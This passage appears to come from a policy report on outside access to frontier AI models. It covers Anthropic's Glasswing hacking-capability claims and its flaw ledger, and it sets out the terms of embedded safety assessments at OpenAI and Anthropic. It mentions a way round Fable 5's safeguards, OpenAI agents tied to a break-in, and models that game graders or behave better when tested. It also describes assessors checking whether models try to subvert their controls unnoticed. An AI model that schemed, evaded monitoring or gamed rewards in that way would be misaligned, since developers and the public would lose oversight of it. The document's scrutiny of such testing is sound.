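| 9 June | The public gets Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking; Glasswing partners get the same model without them, as Claude Mythos 5 |
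| 12 June | Anthropic disables both new models for everyone after a US government order, and later restores them |
| August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but can't use it directly |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

### Outside tests of the hacking claims

Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Outsiders have confirmed the second much better than the first.

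The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and reported them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in breaking into a system, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

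Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network in that round. The institute later reported 3 successes in 10 attempts with the version that Glasswing partners had received, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Testers had used two versions, and the early one was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, which explains why some people had concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special.

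Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Most of them test the ability to exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI ran no new tests for this review. It used scores from the UK institute, developers' system cards, public leaderboards and companies that had access. On the ExploitBench benchmark, it had full records of every other model's runs but only summary scores for the partners' version of Mythos Preview. The finding that the model was a big advance in exploiting flaws is fairly solid, because several testers using different methods agreed on it. However, a university that doubted the finding had no way to repeat the work.

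The evidence on finding flaws is much harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. That would be strong evidence if Mozilla had put the same effort into both searches, but Anthropic didn't say whether it had.

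The results for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were weaker. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, and the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But several AI scanners had already examined curl, so there may have been few flaws left for a better one to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

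### Cheaper models and the same flaws

Other critics tried cheaper models on the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. AISLE, a startup that also finds software flaws, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the publicised ones. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), a critical briefing for company boards, describes a two-minute run that cost $0.75 and produced eight findings, two of which matched Anthropic's examples. If attackers could already find the same flaws for less than a dollar, withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic suggested.

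Recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program, though. Suppose a program has 10,000 blocks of code and one contains a serious flaw. A model that flags flawed blocks 90% of the time and harmless ones 5% of the time looks excellent when researchers show it only the flawed block. On the whole program, it would raise about 500 false alarms, while a model with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about ten.

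Cheap models can still be useful because many people can run them in parallel, but somebody has to check every finding. A low price is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also report how much code the model searched and how many of its findings were real.

Most of the parties had something to sell. AISLE's claim makes a competitor's model look less special, Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out, and several partners that praised the model sell security products. The sceptics have better evidence in Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, which notes that AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. This shows that others could find at least one such flaw without being told where to look.

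A fair trial would give each model the same budget and the same unfamiliar code. Reviewers who didn't know which model wrote each report would then check the findings. Anthropic could have let a few outside teams run this trial on its servers in April, so the need to keep the model away from attackers doesn't explain why the question was still open in June.

### Who got in, and who complained

Admission to Glasswing was largely by invitation, so there is no acceptance rate to calculate. None of the launch partners counts as an unaffiliated researcher, because each had a partnership with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered the model to participants through their cloud services. The partners' job was to secure software, which they were well placed to do because they know their own code and can fix it. Their job was not to study the model, although AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now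 offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) used the word "research".

Some outsiders supported the restriction, including the independent developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Others objected that they had to take Anthropic's word. An expert quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* suspected hype because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model or see how much people had helped it. In June, the security researcher Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint about missing details. His *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

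Anthropic answered that publishing details too early would put users at risk. By convention, researchers disclose a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The risk to users is a good reason to keep an unpatched flaw secret, but it doesn't explain why unaffiliated researchers couldn't test the model on old flaws that were already public.

The US government imposed the broadest exclusion on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026) reports that it replied that the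 method was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. Days before the order, Anthropic had extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, so whether a developer can keep a promise to admit foreign researchers may depend on its government.

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, complained less about exclusion than about the work Glasswing created. Anthropic acknowledged in May that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. In October it launched an opt-in scanning service for maintainers and said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that had asked for every report. Stenberg received 45 reports on curl. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

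Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. That makes the inclusion test possible for the first time, if Anthropic publishes how many unaffiliated applicants it accepts and refuses.

### What the public ledger reveals

Anthropic publishes a dashboard with overall totals and a ledger with an entry for each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows little more than a date and a cryptographic fingerprint of the full description. When Anthropic later reveals the description, anyone can check it against the fingerprint, so the company can't change it unnoticed. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic also promises never to remove a fingerprint, even if the finding turns out to be wrong. The ledger is close to the register that would let outsiders count missing results, and it shows that a developer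 can record a dangerous finding without publishing an attack.

The ledger covers only part of the work. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, while Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. It omits scans that found nothing, so readers can't tell how common those were. It also omits flaws that partners found and fixed in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Anthropic said in May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but outsiders can't check most of that total.

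Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has followed the ledger since it appeared. In November he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic had yet to report another 193 and had withdrawn 419, and 1,654 were duplicates. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calls the results a "staggering failure", partly because the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

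Anthropic's dashboard shows different results for the same period. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

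The dashboard gained 208 patches while the ledger gained 15, so maintainers were still fixing flaws. The dashboard includes every flaw that maintainers have patched since Anthropic reported it. The ledger may lag because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and generally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing full details.

Even the higher figure is low. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, according to a copy of the dashboard's text posted on Openwall (2026), a security site. If all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by that date, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Some of the 1,596 were probably duplicates, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but neither seems likely to explain most of the gap.

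Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of all candidates. They counted a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer was unlikely to fix it. About 63% of the reports to maintainers came directly from Anthropic, without the same independent check, so the 94.2% confirmation rate doesn't describe most of what maintainers received.

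Claude's severity ratings were less reliable. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the ratings, since critics could not have made the comparison without them.

### Fable 5 as a looser arrangement

Anthropic said on 22 May that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview. It released Fable 5 18 days later. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that separate AI systems check each request and redirect anything about cybersecurity, and most questions about biology or chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the redirected requests are harmless.

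The public release therefore let far more people study how such a model reasons or whether it deceives its users, but they couldn't use it to check the claims about hacking, because the weaker model answers those requests. Fable 5 also offers a partial comparison with a less restrictive alternative. Anthropic opened up most uses of the model within nine weeks but kept the dangerous one, hacking, closed, so the release doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had got that ability too.

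It also doesn't prove that Anthropic could have done the same in April, since the company says it spent the intervening months improving the safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for a reward and found no universal jailbreak, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The government's order came three days after the release. The looser arrangement carried some extra risk, but nobody has measured how much.

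GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public that April, offers a second comparison. It roughly matched the early version of Mythos Preview at hacking, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its review that no catastrophe followed. This is mildly reassuring about public access with safeguards, but less informative about the stronger version that Glasswing partners used.

### How much time the restriction bought

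The restriction could help defenders only until attackers got a similar model elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated that an average leading developer would catch up with Mythos Preview in about seven months, by early November 2026. The confidence interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027.

Open-weight models matter most here, because nobody can recall them. If the best ones are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between July 2026 and April 2027. Matching Mythos Preview's hacking ability could take longer, because that ability was far ahead of the trend.

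Defenders were slow to patch flaws in the time they had. On 2 November, almost seven months after the restriction began, Anthropic knew of no patch for 4,458 of the 5,087 open-source flaws it had reported. The main bottleneck was maintainers' limited time, and keeping the model secret for longer would not by itself have given them more hours to work on fixes.

Companies fixing their own code moved much faster, using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, by Anthropic's count. Those flaws may have been easier or less serious, and the companies didn't have to wait for volunteers. Still, the figure is some evidence that a public model, with good tools and people ready to make the fixes, could provide some of the protection Anthropic sought from the restricted one.

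It is unclear whether the restriction prevented any attacks. VulnCheck attributed 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but, as with GPT-2, few attacks would also be expected if the restriction had worked.

Anthropic now plans to shorten the disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Outsiders could then check Anthropic's most serious claims sooner. But if maintainers keep patching at their 2026 pace, attackers could read about many of those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

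## Case report: outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each let outside evaluators work inside the company. METR has published what it found at Anthropic. Four organisations signed agreements with OpenAI in November but have yet to publish their main reports, so the evidence about OpenAI mostly concerns the terms of those agreements.

### From a break-in to a pledge

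METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in did not cover how the behaviour of OpenAI's agents arose in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

The post gives three reasons for looking inside the company. A model can do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the first two reasons are hard to dispute, since outsiders can't learn how a company supervises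 its internal models by prompting the public one.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the access of an employee, and that Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Apollo Research says the companies' commitment covers training, evaluation and deployment. "Employee-like access" is a vague standard, since a new recruit and a head of research may see very different things. Still, most employees can talk to colleagues and read internal messages without negotiating access each time.

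Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for doing so. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix findings before publication. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but makes less sense for a finding about something that already happened in training, which the company can't fix by waiting.

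The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter provides a standard for judging what followed. In it, the Forum asked for several organisations with different expertise and for full editorial control. OpenAI's agreements include several such organisations but do not grant full editorial control.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic began on 12 August, a month before Altman's pledge, and ended on 29 October. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

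METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because if it was, the company's models might improve faster than anyone could check them. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The measurement behind this estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks.

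| How METR measured the change | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would exaggerate the recent jump and make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case including other developers may hide some of its progress.

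METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, AI raised it by about 80% and other factors raised it by about 20%. If the pace rose to only 1.4 times its earlier level, AI raised it by about 32%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and research also involves choosing which questions to ask.

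### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Readers can't check the most important parts of this assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish those conclusions in broad terms.

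Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason involves both business and safety, because information that helps a rival catch up is a trade secret and could also speed up a dangerous race. Only an independent reviewer who compared the redacted and unredacted versions could tell which concern explains a particular redaction.

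METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. Publishing everything might therefore have caused more disagreement than it resolved. But other experts would be most useful when the evidence is ambiguous, because they might notice an interpretation that both teams had missed.

Despite the redactions, the report led many people to expect faster progress, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more powerful AI.) Those readers relied largely on METR's judgement and reputation.

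METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic had discussed the risks of automated research in a public report in August, and METR read a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The second is still unwelcome for a developer, and it was published even though Anthropic had a right to redact.

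METR examined one question in depth, which is less than Anthropic seemed to promise in September. Nothing here shows that METR had the same access as an employee, and Lorica points out that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and on the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

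| Assessor | What it will examine | Models and records it will see | Who gets the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring records | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that existing checks missed | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run | The public, after redactions |
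| Goodfire | Faults in training that show up in a model's internal activity | Models' internal activity, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments | The public for released models; a board committee for everything |

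Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR will choose its own priorities within the selected run. METR has also reached a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is mostly what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, which gives the public no independent check.

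Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If all six work full-time, that is about 104 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR spent at Anthropic. By comparison, Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. But more time helps only if assessors can see the relevant records.

### Who decides on Transluce's access

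Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and temporary workspace. Declining payment removes one source of pressure on Transluce, but OpenAI keeps several others. OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each team member after screening them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. During the pilot, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

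The two organisations also plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so Transluce has something to lose if the relationship goes badly. The Gujarat experiment took both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the factories, while OpenAI's arrangement changes only the payment.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the disagreement with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board and has an independent oversight role. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if those steps don't settle the disagreement. This is better than leaving every decision to the managers whose work is under review. But the committee is part of OpenAI's structure, so an assessor whose objection is rejected can appeal further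 only to the public.

OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These protocols could address Bak-Coleman's worry about an evaluator who receives a job offer from the company during an evaluation, if the cooling-off periods are long enough.

### Results that stay inside

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses internally but hasn't released. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, but Transluce may publish results only about released models.

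OpenAI has a plausible reason to want this rule, since rivals could learn from test results what its next product can do. The rule applies whatever the assessors find, so it looks fairer than a right to suppress bad news. But OpenAI decides which models to release, and it is less likely to release one that behaves badly.

Suppose assessors examine ten models and find serious deception in four of them. OpenAI releases six of the ten, including one of the deceptive models, and keeps the other four internal. If assessors can publish findings only about released models, the public would learn of a problem in one model out of six, or 17%, when the true figure was 40%. The rule would hide the findings on three of the four deceptive models, even though it applies equally to good and bad results.

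Outsiders also have the least other evidence about these models, because nobody outside the company can test them. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators partly on the grounds that serious dangers can arise during internal use. OpenAI could protect its product plans and still inform the public by delaying the results until it releases or retires the model, as long as it set a deadline for publishing them.

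### What employees may tell an assessor

Apollo agreed to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz.

If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had failed for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the system's records or have OpenAI confirm it before reporting the failure. Otherwise, it could tell readers only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something relevant.

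The rule has some merit. Employees can be wrong, and a formal statement from the company is better evidence than a casual remark. A formal statement also puts the company on record, so a false one could embarrass it later. But the rule works badly for things that leave no documents, such as pressure on staff to finish a test quickly. An employee may also fear that the request for confirmation will reveal who spoke.

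A second restriction makes private warnings harder. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo can speak with. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to others and had a way to get official statements about things they learned informally.

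Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx also complained that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. The complaint about interviews is stronger, because staff can tell assessors which records to ask for. The academics in Meta's election studies didn't always know which records to request.

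Unrestricted access to Slack would be harder to justify, because the messages may include personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety. The companies could instead let assessors search only for messages about the training run or test they are examining, and have someone independent settle disputes over what is relevant.

### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October. The company said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

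The researchers gave their own account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that he tried to follow policies OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and says senior people at OpenAI knew about this and supported it. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that the IT department had failed to remove, and says she reported it within minutes.

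Outsiders can't tell who is right because neither side has published the messages or the policies in force at the time. Even if the dismissal was justified, employees who saw METR's contact lose his job may be more careful with the next embedded assessor. OpenAI could reduce their fear by writing down how staff may work with outside safety organisations, as Korbak and colleagues asked.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which was among the four organisations in November. Korbak thought the company had given auditors much narrower access. According to NPR, he wrote on X that Altman's pledge had been an "awkward overpromise" and that the company wanted to walk it back quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but Transluce, which has none,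 also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### "One part of one model's training"

Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about the scope of the assessment less than three weeks after their agreement was announced. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Faisal (2026) quotes both men in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

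The two statements may conflict less than they seem to. Chen spoke of initial access, and OpenAI had said in November that Apollo would work in two stages, so Apollo could be right about the offer in early December even if OpenAI intended to offer more later. But in November OpenAI had promised selected models and training checkpoints, both in the plural, for the first stage alone. If Meinke described the December offer correctly, it was narrower than what OpenAI had promised for that stage.

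The scope matters because of what Apollo is supposed to check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks before the agreement, set out four claims that a developer should be able to make about its models. OpenAI's announcement adopted nearly the same four.

| Claim | What checking it requires | Could one part of one model's training be enough? |
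| --- | --- | --- |
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, rewards and saved versions from the whole of training | Only for that part |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The model itself, and freedom to try new tests | No, unless Apollo can also test the resulting model |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Records of how staff used the models | No |
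| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The monitoring systems, and examples on which to test them | Only for reasoning in that part |

Apollo defines subversion as a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. The third claim is the hardest to verify. Suppose staff used a model in a million sessions and it attempted subversion in ten of them. Assessors who read 10,000 sessions at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt. They would have to rely on OpenAI's monitoring to find suspicious sessions, so finding no attempts would be weak evidence unless they had also confirmed the fourth claim.

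Nightingale reached a similar conclusion. In a memo quoted by Faisal, it called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". It also said that OpenAI had offered less than it announced in November, and that the announcement itself fell short of Altman's promise. Nightingale's founder, Von Arx, also criticised the programme to NPR, so the memo and the interview shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

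Apollo knew from the start that the terms were limited. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had said earlier that they didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and Apollo announced the project as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. It had reason to accept a modest start in the hope of getting more later, and to complain publicly because public pressure may help it negotiate. Neither motive makes Meinke's description false. OpenAI could settle most of the factual dispute by publishing the scope it offered Apollo, with any secret names removed.

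Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has pointed to outside assessors as an alternative. That argument depends on the assessors seeing enough to find something wrong, so OpenAI has more at stake than its relationship with Apollo. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, answered the criticism by telling Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, which doesn't address what Apollo can see.

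### Limits that readers know about

The public knows about the dispute because Apollo was free to describe its limits. Apollo calls this freedom "meta-transparency" and treated it as essential to the agreement. METR and Transluce secured similar rights.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer may redact, or ask to have redacted | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Any non-public information |
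| What the assessor may disclose about its limits | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, which is equally likely to have arisen in any of five parts of its training. Suppose also that assessors catch 90% of the faults in whatever they examine, with no false alarms. If they find nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 2.4% if they examined all five parts, but only to about 17% if they examined one.

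If assessors who saw only one part truthfully write "We found no evidence of subversion," readers need to know how much the assessors saw to use the right figure. Readers who assume that they saw everything will think the model about seven times safer than the evidence justifies.

Undisclosed limits have already misled readers elsewhere, as when Meta changed Facebook's feed during the election experiment without reporting it. METR's report on Anthropic also has large gaps, but it includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see which conclusions rest on hidden material.

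Disclosure gives readers a reason to be less confident, but they still don't know what the missing evidence would have shown. Developers may also come to treat disclosure as sufficient. A company could refuse most requests, let the assessor say so in an appendix, and still advertise that outsiders had assessed its model. Transluce's promise to report each request and its outcome makes this harder, because readers could see that OpenAI had refused, say, nine requests out of twelve. The count could still be misleading if Transluce stopped asking for things it expected OpenAI to refuse.

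### Applying the four tests

Both companies do poorly on inclusion, which outsiders can already judge. Each company chose its own assessors, and neither has published a list of organisations that asked for access and were refused. None of the four assessors at OpenAI now counts as unaffiliated, because each has signed an agreement with the company.

Several of the four assessors already had ties to OpenAI. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on three studies of how models scheme or respond to tests, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. METR had recently tested OpenAI's monitoring. According to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. None of the four is a university. Having an independent body award even one place would show whether newcomers find different problems.

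The record on replication is weak at Anthropic. Other researchers could use public benchmark scores to check whether progress has sped up, but they don't have the internal data behind METR's main conclusions. At OpenAI, there is nothing to retest until the reports appear, though Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests and can run some of its own on the same models. The assessors mostly have different questions, as the Forum wanted in its letter, so they will rarely check each other's findings. Letting Apollo and METR examine the same training run separately would provide that check without giving anyone new access.

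Publication of null and unfavourable results looks better. METR published one conclusion favourable to Anthropic and one unfavourable. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also found, unfavourably, that models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses. Stronger evidence about OpenAI will come when the reports are published. Apollo has announced its four claims and two reports in advance, so readers will be able to see whether it confirmed, refuted or failed to settle each claim. Goodfire plans to publish findings as the work progresses, without such a list for readers to check against. Transluce's results on internal-only models will not be published, whatever they show.

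It is also too early to compare this access with a less restrictive alternative, but the assessors are collecting some of the evidence for that comparison. The requests that OpenAI refuses show what the assessors wanted to see and couldn't. If OpenAI grants some of those requests in the broader assessment planned for 2027, Transluce could report whether the new records changed its conclusions. METR has worked inside both companies and could compare what it learned from about 15 interviews at Anthropic with what it learns from training records at OpenAI.

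Neither comparison would measure the added risk. To measure it, the companies would have to report security incidents involving embedded assessors, including near misses, as well as how many assessors they admitted and what those assessors could access. Without those figures, neither OpenAI nor its critics can show whether employee-like access would be too dangerous.
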